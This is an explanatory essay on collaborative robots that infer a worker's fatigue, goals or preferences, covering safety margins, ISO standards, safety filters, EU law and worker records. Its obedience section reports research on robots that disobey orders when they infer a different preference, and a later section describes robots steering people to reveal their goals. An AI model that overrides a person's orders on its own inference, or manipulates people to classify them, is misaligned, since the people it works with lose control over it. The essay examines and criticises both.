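The onion-sorting robot moves faster when it infers that its partner is tired. Sengadu Suresh warns that this extra speed puts an active person at risk, so the robot could hurt someone if its inference is wrong.

### A pause mistaken for fatigue

Suppose a rested worker stops sorting to answer a colleague. The robot detects several idle steps, infers fatigue and speeds up. The worker then turns back and reaches across the belt while the arm is still moving faster. This reach puts the worker's hand in danger before the robot can correct its inference. The reach is good evidence that the worker is active, and the fatigue filter would respond to it in a single step. But if the robot updates its belief once a second and the hand moves at 1.6 metres per second, the hand can travel 1.6 metres before the next update.

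The onion-sorting tests could not produce this failure, because participants signalled fatigue with a thumbs-down, so the robot never had to interpret a pause. The reward that Sengadu Suresh used to compare policies also had no penalty for collisions. IRL can't easily learn this penalty, because skilled demonstrators avoid collisions and their recordings don't show how bad one would be. Sengadu Suresh suggests adding recordings of failures so the algorithm learns to score failures very low. Recordings of a fast arm hitting a person would have to come from a simulation.

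The robot's speed was a safety problem even without any inference. To keep people from having to wait for the arm, Sengadu Suresh raised its speed and acceleration beyond the prescribed limits, overrode some safety checks in the driver software, and raised the threshold for protective stops, in which the arm halts abruptly and locks its joints. This cut the time per onion to about 7 seconds, less than half the previous time. The robot also had far fewer safety violations, but raising the threshold would reduce them even if the movements were no safer.

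### How sure should the robot be before it speeds up?

Suppose speeding up gains *g* if the person is tired and costs *c* if they are not. If the robot's belief in fatigue is *b*, the expected result of speeding up is

$$b\,g - (1-b)\,c$$

This is positive only when

$$b > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

With *g* = 1 and *c* = 99, the robot should speed up only if it is more than 99% sure. The value of *c* is an average over all the times the robot wrongly speeds up, and in most of them nobody gets hurt. For example, *c* is 99 if the person reaches into the arm's path in one in fifty of those times and the resulting collision is 4,950 times as bad as the gain is good.

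Nobody can measure *c* precisely, since it compares the harm of an injury with the value of sorting more onions. But speeding up only gets some extra onions sorted while the person rests, which is a reason to set a high threshold. Even so, a robot that speeds up twenty times a shift, each time with a belief of exactly 99%, will be wrong about once every five shifts.

The rule also assumes that the belief is *calibrated*, meaning that the robot is right 99% of the time when it reports 99%. If it is right only 90% of the time, speeding up loses 9 on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9. The worker's pause could easily cause this error. With the fatigue filter's likelihoods but a fixed type, five idle steps raise the belief in fatigue from 10% to 99.5%, although a single conversation may explain all five. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would delay the mistake by only two idle steps.

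*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing calibration by comparing the robot's confidence with how often it is right. To be 95% sure that the error rate at a given level of confidence is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 cases in a row without an error. The cases should include conversations, dropped tools and other ordinary reasons to pause.

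Pagliarani and colleagues also propose a rule that applies directly to safety margins. For each possible action, the robot makes a deliberately low estimate of the margin left before a safety limit. In validation trials, the actual margin should fall below this estimate no more often than the engineers have allowed, say 1% of the time. The robot takes the action only if the low estimate is on the safe side of the limit, and otherwise switches to a fallback such as slowing down. They have not tested this rule, and it depends on validation trials that resemble real work.

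Engineers can also make mistakes less harmful. If a separate safeguard reduced *c* from 99 to 1, the threshold would drop from 99% to 50%. The safeguard has to work regardless of what the robot believes about the person.

### A distance that suits every type

One safeguard of this kind is speed-and-separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot slows or stops before they can touch. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula for the distance the robot must keep. If the person and the robot each move at a constant speed until the robot brakes, it becomes

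$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

where:

- *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other.
- *T*ᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and *T*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- *C* allows for how far a hand can enter the monitored area before the sensors detect it.
- *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

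As an illustration, take a person who approaches at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 0.25 m/s. If the robot's speed doubles and it brakes at the same constant rate, the stopping time doubles to 0.6 seconds. Before adding *C* and the two position errors, the distances are:

| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
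| Person's movement | 64 cm | 112 cm |
| Robot's movement before braking | 2.5 cm | 5 cm |
| Robot's movement while braking | 3.8 cm | 15 cm |
| Total | 70 cm | 132 cm |

Most of the extra 62 cm is the distance the person covers by moving for 0.3 seconds longer while the robot stops. A robot with stronger brakes would need much less room.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the person is tired, so it protects a worker whose type is missing from the robot's list as well as any other. But it uses an assumed speed of 1.6 m/s, which is a brisk walk, and a hand can move faster. At 2 m/s, the distance for the faster robot rises to 1.6 metres.

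With these numbers, the onion sorter could not use its faster mode while its partner's hands were a metre away, whatever probability it assigned to the partner being tired. If a tired worker steps well back from the belt, the robot can speed up based on the distance alone.

The distance rule needs reliable sensors. Sengadu Suresh notes that the onion sorter could lose track of the person if the arm blocks the camera's view, the software fails to detect them, or they step out of the frame. If a system loses track of a person, it should stop, just as it would if they were close.

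### Limits on force

When the task requires close contact, engineers can instead limit how hard the robot can hit or squeeze someone. ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for different parts of the body and allows more force in a brief impact than when a body part is trapped.

A simple model shows how speed affects the force of an impact. If the body part behaves like a spring with stiffness *k* and absorbs all the energy of the collision, the peak force is

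$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$$

where *v* is the speed of the impact and μ is a combined mass, which is always less than the mass of the arm or of the body part. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg hits a 0.6 kg hand with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The peak force is about 100 newtons at 0.5 m/s and 200 newtons at 1 m/s.

Pagliarani and colleagues express safety as a margin, 1 − F/F_max, where F is the contact force and F_max is the maximum allowed. With an illustrative limit of 150 newtons, doubling the speed takes the margin from 0.33 to −0.33, and a negative margin means the force exceeds the limit. Padding or a lighter arm improves the margin regardless of what the robot infers.

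A force limit does not prevent every injury. Pagliarani and colleagues note that sharp tools and clamping need further criteria, and that force limits should suit the people and the task. Raising the threshold for protective stops, as Sengadu Suresh did, may let the robot's arm press harder on a trapped hand before the arm stops.

### How reliable must a safeguard be?

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now includes much of this material. ISO (2025) published the new edition of Part 2 in February 2025. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists safety requirements for collaborative applications among the additions to Part 1. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, which will later become a separate standard, although ISO's page still describes the specification as a complement to ISO 10218. Machine Design also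 reports that the new edition explicitly covers the whole application, including its intended use and the parts the robot handles. These parts affect safety because an arm that is safe when handling onions may not be safe when handling knives.

The standard also specifies how reliable safety functions must be. These are parts of the system, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop, whose failure would put people at risk. The 2011 edition generally required "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes to set these requirements and, according to ANSI, includes a test of maximum force for Class I robots.

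A belief about a person's type is far less reliable than this. A robot that updates its belief once a second makes 3,600 updates an hour. Even if only one update in a million led to a dangerous mistake, there would be one every 278 hours, or about every 35 eight-hour shifts. The comparison is rough because performance levels measure equipment failures, not mistaken guesses, but the gap is more than a thousandfold. The robot can therefore use type inference to request a higher speed, but a separate safety function should control whether the request is allowed.

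### Giving more room to people who are hard to predict

The robot's beliefs can still improve safety if they make it more careful when it understands a person poorly. In 2018, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed *confidence-aware prediction* for this purpose. As in the cup-carrying experiments, the robot estimates a person's rationality β along with their goal, in this case the place they are heading for. When the person's movements fit none of the goals the robot considers, its belief shifts towards a low β. Its predictions then spread out, so it keeps clear of a larger area.

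Suppose a person can walk towards a goal or away from it, and walking towards it is worth 2 more to them. They walk away 5% of the time if β is 1.5 and 45% of the time if β is 0.1. If the robot considers the two values of β equally likely, it predicts a 25% chance that the person will walk away. After seeing them do so once, it assigns a 90% probability to β being 0.1, and the predicted chance that they will walk away again rises to 41%.

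Early versions of this method were too slow for a fast robot among several people, because they calculated a probability for every position a person could reach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. For each future, the program draws a goal and a β from the current belief and then simulates the person's steps. A prediction for one person took about 8 milliseconds.

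Lu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that shared a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people, who walked to randomly chosen places unknown to the robot. The robot averaged 0.7 m/s with one planner and reached 1.1 m/s with another that reacted faster. They report no collisions but describe several "near-misses", which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and people's behaviour. They do not give the number of near-misses or compare the robot with one that used a simpler method.

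Two of Lu and colleagues' choices would be risky beside a conveyor. The first planner added a large penalty to any path with at least a 10% chance of collision, but if it found no collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept following its previous one. The robot was also too cautious at first because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space, so they excluded fast movement from the predictions for anyone standing still. That may work in a room where people are walking around, but it would be wrong for a sorter who pauses and then suddenly reaches across the belt.

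Confidence-aware prediction copes with a missing goal if the person's movements are unlikely under every goal on the list. If the movements happen to fit a wrong goal, the robot stays confident in its predictions and gives the person too little room. The method also doesn't model people's reactions to the robot, which Lu and colleagues often observed. It makes the robot more careful in many of the situations that call for care, but this version has no formal guarantee of safety.

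### Dropping a precaution when the belief allows it

A *belief-space safety filter* uses the belief in the opposite way, to relax precautions that no longer seem necessary. It guards only against actions that people of the still-plausible types might take, rather than against anything that any person might do, as a conventional filter does. Engineers specify a set of possible actions and a threshold for each type. If the belief in a type falls below its threshold, the filter ignores that type's actions, except those that another plausible type could also take.

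The filter then calculates how safe the robot can remain if the person does the worst thing still on the list. Let *z* combine the physical situation *x* with the robot's belief, and let *m*(*x*) be the current safety margin, which is negative after a collision. The value of a situation is

$$V(z) = \min\left\{ m(x),\ \max_{u}\, \min_{v \in \hat{U}(z)} V(z') \right\}$$

where *u* is the robot's action, *v* is the person's action, Û(z) is the set of actions that the filter still considers possible, and *z′* is the next situation. The calculation includes what the robot will learn, because *z′* contains the updated belief. If the planned action would take V below a chosen level, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

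Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tested such a filter in a simulation of a car and a person crossing the road. The person could be on foot or on a Segway, and could be heading for any of nine places. They had learned to cause collisions, partly by moving in ways that kept the car unsure of their type. In 1,000 trials, the car stayed safe 94.3% of the time and completed its task 99.8% of the time. With a filter that ignored the car's beliefs, those rates were 77.7% and 37.6%.

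To certify a failure rate, Hu ran N trials, counted the *k* failures, and looked for a rate ε that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \leq 10^{-5}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. When this probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower than ε. With 438 failures in 20,000 trials, Hu could certify that the car would stay safe at least 97.34% of the time.

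Wrong inference caused much of the danger. In 475 of these trials, the person did something that the filter had ruled out, and 338 of them (71%) ended unsafely. When the inference held, about 0.5% of trials ended unsafely. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference was likely to fail. In those situations, the car would hand control back to a human driver or use a more cautious filter. The classifier rejected about 4.7% of situations. Of 20,000 new trials that started from accepted situations, 107 failed, and the certified figure rose to 99.21%. The inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 failures.

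These figures apply only to people who behave like the simulated person. Leaving a type off the list does no harm if its actions also belong to a type the filter hasn't ruled out. Otherwise, the robot may be unprepared for those actions, and the certificate doesn't cover people of that type unless similar people appeared in the trials. Hu's simulated person reacts to the car but follows one fixed strategy. The guarantee also assumes that the filter's actions don't change the distribution of interactions, and Hu acknowledges that this assumption may fail when people respond strongly to the robot.

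The filter's safety depends on its threshold, as the onion sorter shows. Hu used 20% for the choice between pedestrian and Segway rider. With the same threshold for a rested worker, the filter would stop preparing for that worker's movements after three idle steps, because the belief in fatigue would be 84%. The filter would then allow the faster mode just as the worker finished the conversation and reached for an onion. With *g* = 1 and *c* = 99, the filter should keep preparing for a rested worker until the belief in that type falls below 1%.

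More trials would raise the safety rate this method can certify, but only slowly. Even with no failures in 20,000 trials, it could certify a rate of only about 99.94%. Certifying fewer than one failure in a million would take more than 11 million trials without a failure.

### Setting the margin from past errors

*Conformal risk control* starts from the errors that a prediction model has made in the past, and chooses a safety margin that would have covered nearly all of them. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, combined it with a *control barrier function*, a rule that makes the robot approach more slowly as it gets closer to a person. In their tests, the robot had to stay at least 1 metre away, so with *d* as the distance in metres, the barrier was

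$$h = d^2 - 1$$

The rule allows *h* to shrink each second by no more than its current value. At 2 metres, *h* is 3, and the robot and the person may approach each other at up to 0.75 m/s. At 1.5 metres, the limit is about 0.42 m/s, and at 1 metre it is zero.

The robot's calculation may be wrong because it depends on predicting what the person will do next, so Gonzales and colleagues subtract a margin λ from the allowed rate. They choose the smallest λ that past errors exceed by no more than α on average. Suppose nine of ten past errors were 0.2 and one was 0.5. If α is 0.01, λ must be 0.4, because the large error then exceeds the margin by 0.1, which averages to 0.01 over the ten. The full method also gives recent errors more weight and corrects for sample size. At 2 metres, a margin of 0.4 lowers the maximum approach speed from 0.75 to 0.65 m/s. A small neural network learns to predict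 a suitable λ for each situation, so the robot can be more careful when people are harder to predict.

Gonzales and colleagues ran 100 simulated encounters with one person walking towards the robot and 500 with crowds based on recordings of real pedestrians. The table compares three versions of the robot.

| Safety margin | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
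|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted to the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin is a large improvement over having none, but the robot still missed the 99% safety target. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network that predicts λ. Another reason may be that the steps they list for the moving robot use λ alone, while their theorem guarantees a safety probability of 1 − γ if the robot adds at least α/γ to λ. For a 99% guarantee with α at 0.01, this extra margin is at least 1.

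Even a true 99% guarantee would apply only to each time step separately, and an encounter with one person lasted up to 80 steps. If the robot had an independent 1% chance of breaking the safety rule at each step, it would have a 55% chance of breaking it at least once in 80 steps.

The method uses no list of types, so a missing type matters only if the person is harder to predict than the people in the calibration data. If the data include similar people, their errors increase the margin. Otherwise, the margin may be too small, and Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the method performs worse when conditions change after calibration. People's adaptation to the robot is also a problem, because the recordings behind the crowd model contain no robots. Workers who learn that a robot always yields may start to cut in front of it, and the earlier errors would then no longer predict the new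 ones well.

### Has a wrong inference hurt anyone?

None of these works attributes an actual injury to a robot's mistake about someone's intent or type. Sengadu Suresh includes a photograph of a collaborative robot colliding with a person who had entered its workspace while it was moving, but the caption mentions neither an injury nor a mistaken inference. Lu and colleagues describe near-misses, which they blame partly on their model of people. Hu links unsafe outcomes directly to wrong inference, but only in simulation.

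This is weak evidence of safety, because few people have worked beside robots that infer types. Even if none of the 15 rounds of onion sorting with the type-based policy involved a collision, the true rate could be as high as 18% per round. An ordinary accident report might also not show the cause. To tell whether a wrong belief led to an injury, investigators would need a record of the robot's belief at the time and how it affected the robot's speed. Any robot that changes its speed according to a person's type should keep such a record.

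### What caution costs

A robot can avoid relying on its inference by always preparing for every type, but it may then be too slow to help. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots that only try to avoid contact may stop or withdraw so often that collaboration becomes impossible. In tests by Gonzales and colleagues with a single person, a robot using a fixed margin never hit the person but reached its goal in only 14% of encounters.

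More caution can make people less safe. In the crowd, the robot with the fixed margin had more than three times as many collisions as the one with the adjusted margin, perhaps because a robot that hesitates stays in people's way for longer. Hu's car was also less safe when its filter prepared for every type. Preparing for everything can leave a robot with no action that counts as safe, so it has to choose among bad ones. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend also building safety into the robot's normal plan, because a filter that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly.

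The robot can often avoid both risks by asking. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and always gets a correct answer. With *g* = 1, *c* = 99 and a 95% belief in fatigue, the expected payoff is −4 for speeding up without asking, 0 for staying slow, and 0.85 for asking first. Asking remains the best choice until the belief exceeds 99.9%.

The worker's answer can go out of date, however, so the robot needs different rules for speeding up and slowing down. It should speed up only after the worker agrees and the measured distance allows it, but slow down as soon as the distance becomes too short, whatever it has inferred. The onion sorter's thumbs-down already gives the worker control over speeding up. Workers in the tests also gave a thumbs-up before they went back to sorting, but a real worker will sometimes forget, so the robot shouldn't depend on that gesture to slow down.

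## What say do workers have over a robot that classifies them?

Suppose a worker has told a robot nine times to hold a box low, and now says "high". If the robot assumes that people order what they want 90% of the time, the ten orders give odds of about 43 million to 1 that this worker prefers the box low. If the worker misspoke, the robot should leave the box where it is. But the worker may instead have a sore shoulder today, a possibility the robot's model leaves out.

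### When an order contradicts the inference

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared two robots that receive an order at every step. One always obeys. The other uses IRL to estimate the person's reward function from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under this estimate. The expected gain from the second approach is the *autonomy advantage*:

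$$\Delta = E\left[R(s,a) - R(s,o)\right]$$

Here *o* is the order, *a* is the action the robot takes, and R is the person's true reward function. For an obedient robot, Δ is always zero. If the worker gives the right order 90% of the time, an obedient robot holds the box in the right place 90% of the time, while a robot that has inferred the worker's preference does so nearly every time.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well, on average, by acting on its belief about what the person wants as by following orders, and that it does better unless the person always gives the best order. The benefit is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

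A wrong reward model undermines this argument. In simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could earn less than an obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, because it follows an order only if some reward it considers possible makes that order the best action, and extra features make more rewards possible. Even so, it did better than the obedient robot.

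A short list of types gives workers even less say. If each of four types has one favourite box position, a robot that acts on the most likely type will choose only among those four positions. A worker who wants a fifth will never get it, however often they ask.

Milli and colleagues suggest a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders without exception. For each one, it works out which reward would make that single order most probable, and whether it would have followed the order under that reward. If its set of features is complete, it should nearly always have followed the order. If it often would not have, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, a robot that ran this check on its first ten orders earned more reward than one without the check when features were missing, and did as well when none were. A type-based robot could similarly stop relying on its types if,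 say, three of a worker's first ten orders fit none of them.

The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The simulated people in their study had fixed preferences and made only random errors. Real people do not always behave this way, which is a further reason for caution.

In the model, the person who gives the orders is also the person whose preferences the robot is meant to satisfy. In a factory, the employer usually owns the robot and the worker gives the orders. If a worker says "slow down" and the robot carries on because its reward depends on how many onions are sorted, it is overriding the worker for somebody else's benefit, which the proof doesn't support.

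If ignoring a necessary order to stop is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, a robot should ignore the order only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the worker didn't mean it. Few robots could justify that much confidence, so engineers should make robots stop whenever a worker orders them to.

### What people do when they can take over

Some people want control even when the robot's inference works. After the box experiment, several participants told Nikolaidis and colleagues that they would rather command the robot than give up control, and that both automatic versions made unnecessary movements. Others liked being able to stand still while the robot positioned the box, because they had found it hard to work out the right moves themselves.

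People who finished faster under manual control tended to prefer it (r = −0.58). The researchers give no p-value, but if the figure covers all 30 participants, a correlation this strong would occur by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The correlation doesn't show whether skill made people like being in control or whether liking it made them try harder. Either way, giving everyone the same setting would have left some participants unhappy.

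A worker can also take over by pushing the arm. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether the timing of the push helps a robot infer the goal in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. They used recordings of 120 people supervising an arm that put shapes into coloured holes, 64 times per person. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could grab it at any time. This produced 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

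The researchers trained one model to predict when people would intervene, and another to predict the goal from where people grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it. For corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the arm's movement, combining the two models gave a more accurate estimate of the goal than either alone. When the researchers also included later corrections, the combination did worse than the second model alone. Timing also added nothing when the robot already knew where the person had let go, since people usually let go very close to the goal.

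So timing can help a robot respond before a correction is finished. However, Wang and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards and did not test a robot that used timing while people worked with it. They also divided the data by movement, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data, and performance with a new worker may be worse.

How a robot should obey also depends on why people intervene. A model using seven features of the arm's motion predicted interventions better than one using only the path's inefficiency. In earlier work, the same laboratory found that people intervened sooner with a robot that seemed competent, and sometimes corrected it needlessly. A robot that treats every push as precise evidence of what the person wants will therefore draw some wrong conclusions.

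This is a reason for the robot to learn cautiously from corrections, but not to resist them. It can yield to the push immediately and give it little weight when updating its belief, as Bobu and colleagues did with corrections their robot couldn't explain. If the worker was wrong, the result is usually one badly placed part.

### When does steering become manipulation?

A robot can also influence what people do in order to learn about them. The kitchen robot does this without asking, by leading cooks towards choices that reveal their goals. The argument for this is that questions interrupt people, and some people can't easily answer them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a trial with a real robot arm and a researcher as the cook. A kale and tomato smoothie took one extra step with this method and seven to ten with the alternatives,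 and a nut and chocolate parfait took three extra steps instead of eight to ten.

The cook loses very little and still decides what to make. But the same idea has been used to catch people in hide-and-seek, who had good reason to hide their plans. The method works whether or not the person benefits from being understood, so its effectiveness doesn't show that it is acceptable.

A better test is whether the steering would still work if the person knew its purpose. An engineer could tell the cook, "The robot fetches the common ingredients first so that your next choice shows it which dish you're making," and most cooks would probably carry on as before. But suppose a robot leaves the heavy boxes to a worker to find out whether the worker is unwilling to lift them, and a supervisor sees the result. A worker who knew this would lift the boxes even with a sore back. This steering depends on concealment,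 so it is fair to call it manipulation.

Telling workers that a robot steers them toward steps that help it classify them makes the steering more acceptable, but it can't make an unfair arrangement fair. If those steps are also the tiring ones, workers still do more of them. Workers may also consent for fear of losing shifts, so their consent is meaningful only if they can refuse and keep the same job, pay and targets.

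The EU's 2024 AI Act sets a much higher bar, banning manipulation only when the technique seriously distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Fetching a spoon falls far short of that standard, and even the test with heavy boxes might not meet it unless an injury was likely.

### From a guess to a personnel record

During the task, the robot represents a worker's type as a few probabilities in its memory. Once a system stores these with the worker's name and the time, they become a record of how tired, skilled or cooperative the worker seemed. The employer could use this record to plan breaks or assign lighter work, but also to decide whom to discipline or dismiss.

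An error with little effect during the task can do more harm once it is recorded. If the fatigue filter classifies a conversation as tiredness, its estimate falls again as soon as the worker resumes work. But someone who often stops to talk, such as a trainer or a union representative, would collect hundreds of false entries and could appear to be the most tired person on the line. More data would not help, because the filter would keep misclassifying that person in the same way.

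Records of willingness are even less reliable, because they partly depend on how the robot behaves. In Görür and colleagues' simulated factory, workers warned the robot off less than half as often when it adapted to them as when it didn't. A supervisor who counted warnings could therefore blame workers for warnings caused by a badly chosen robot policy.

Employers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information. A rise in estimated fatigue at the end of every night shift would be a good argument for changing the shift, and investigators may need the robot's beliefs to explain an accident. Storing preferences saves workers from reteaching the robot every morning. But employers need only group figures to plan shifts, not a file on each person. Investigators need only the data from around the time of the accident, and preferences can be stored on a card that the worker keeps.

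### What EU law requires

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces, voices or gestures, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, do not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and give the example of detecting tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The onion sorter could therefore estimate fatigue without breaking the ban, but a robot that read frustration from a worker's face to judge their attitude would probably break it.

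The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, although its workplace ban mentions only emotions. Read literally, the definition could cover a robot's guess that someone wants a box lower, and the Act treats permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk. But such a guess seems far from what lawmakers had in mind, since the examples in the recitals are feelings such as anger and satisfaction.

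The Act has a separate high-risk category for AI intended to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. This category doesn't seem to cover a robot that only decides how to hold a box. It may cover one that takes over the heavy parts because it has classified its partner as weak or tired, even if nobody stores the result. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. The Act lets developers argue that some systems in these categories are not high-risk, unless the system profiles people. Estimating a worker's fatigue or skill would normally count as profiling.

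Lawmakers have since postponed these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The dates that matter for a robot that classifies workers are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk duties for task allocation and worker monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
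| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

The rules also make a large exception for older designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A worker-monitoring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The exception does not apply to the ban on inferring emotions.

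The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, it must also communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them in a way operators can understand. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year, solely to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. Safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning need an outside assessment.

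It is less clear which robots count as self-evolving. The box robot's policy is fixed before work starts, and only its belief about the worker changes. A robot that keeps refining its reward function for each worker fits the phrase much better.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for high-risk products. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Industry had asked for this. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that AI rules for regulated products such as machinery should come through each sector's own rules. A manufacturer then has one set of safety rules instead of two that overlap. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *AI Omnibus deal* that the change takes AI in machinery out of the Act's general rules, and that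 the same deal leaves less information in the public database of AI systems.

The industry argument is reasonable for collisions, which machinery inspectors understand well. It is weaker for profiling, since a physically safe robot can still produce an unfair record of a worker. The Omnibus seems to allow for this difference. Its exemption covers AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product's safety, so a system that is high-risk because it allocates tasks or monitors workers should remain under the AI Act. There could still be disputes over a program that serves a safety role and also allocates tasks or monitors workers.

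Companies may also disagree about what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's Omnibus, AI that only assists users or improves performance does not serve a "safety function". The onion sorter's fatigue estimate is meant to improve output. But the definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a wrong estimate could endanger someone by speeding up a robot arm beside their hand.

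### Four controls for the shop floor

The first control is a display that shows the worker the robot's current estimate and how the robot is responding to it, such as "tired: 84%, arm speed raised". A worker who had only paused to talk to someone would see the mistake immediately. The display should face the worker and not the supervisor, or it becomes another monitoring tool.

Workers also need a way to correct the estimate, and the correction must replace the robot's belief instead of counting as one more piece of evidence. With the fixed-type update, ten idle steps produced odds of 380,000 to 1 in favour of fatigue. If a worker pressed a button to report "I'm not tired" and the robot treated that as 99-to-1 evidence, the odds would still be more than 3,800 to 1 in favour of fatigue, and the robot would not change its behaviour.

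The robot loses little if the employer deletes its estimates after each shift. Fatigue estimates are of no use the next day, and a robot that can recognise a preference from three actions can relearn it in about three. Where the law or an accident investigation requires a safety log, the employer can keep it separately, without names where possible, and bar managers from using it in appraisals.

The last control is a neutral mode, where the robot works at a safe default speed, follows direct commands and makes no estimate of the person's type. The box experiment suggests that neutral mode need not be slow, since commanding the robot did not take significantly longer on average than working with learned types. Employers would have to set targets that people can meet in neutral mode, and the system shouldn't record who uses it. Otherwise, choosing not to be classified would become evidence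 that a worker is uncooperative.
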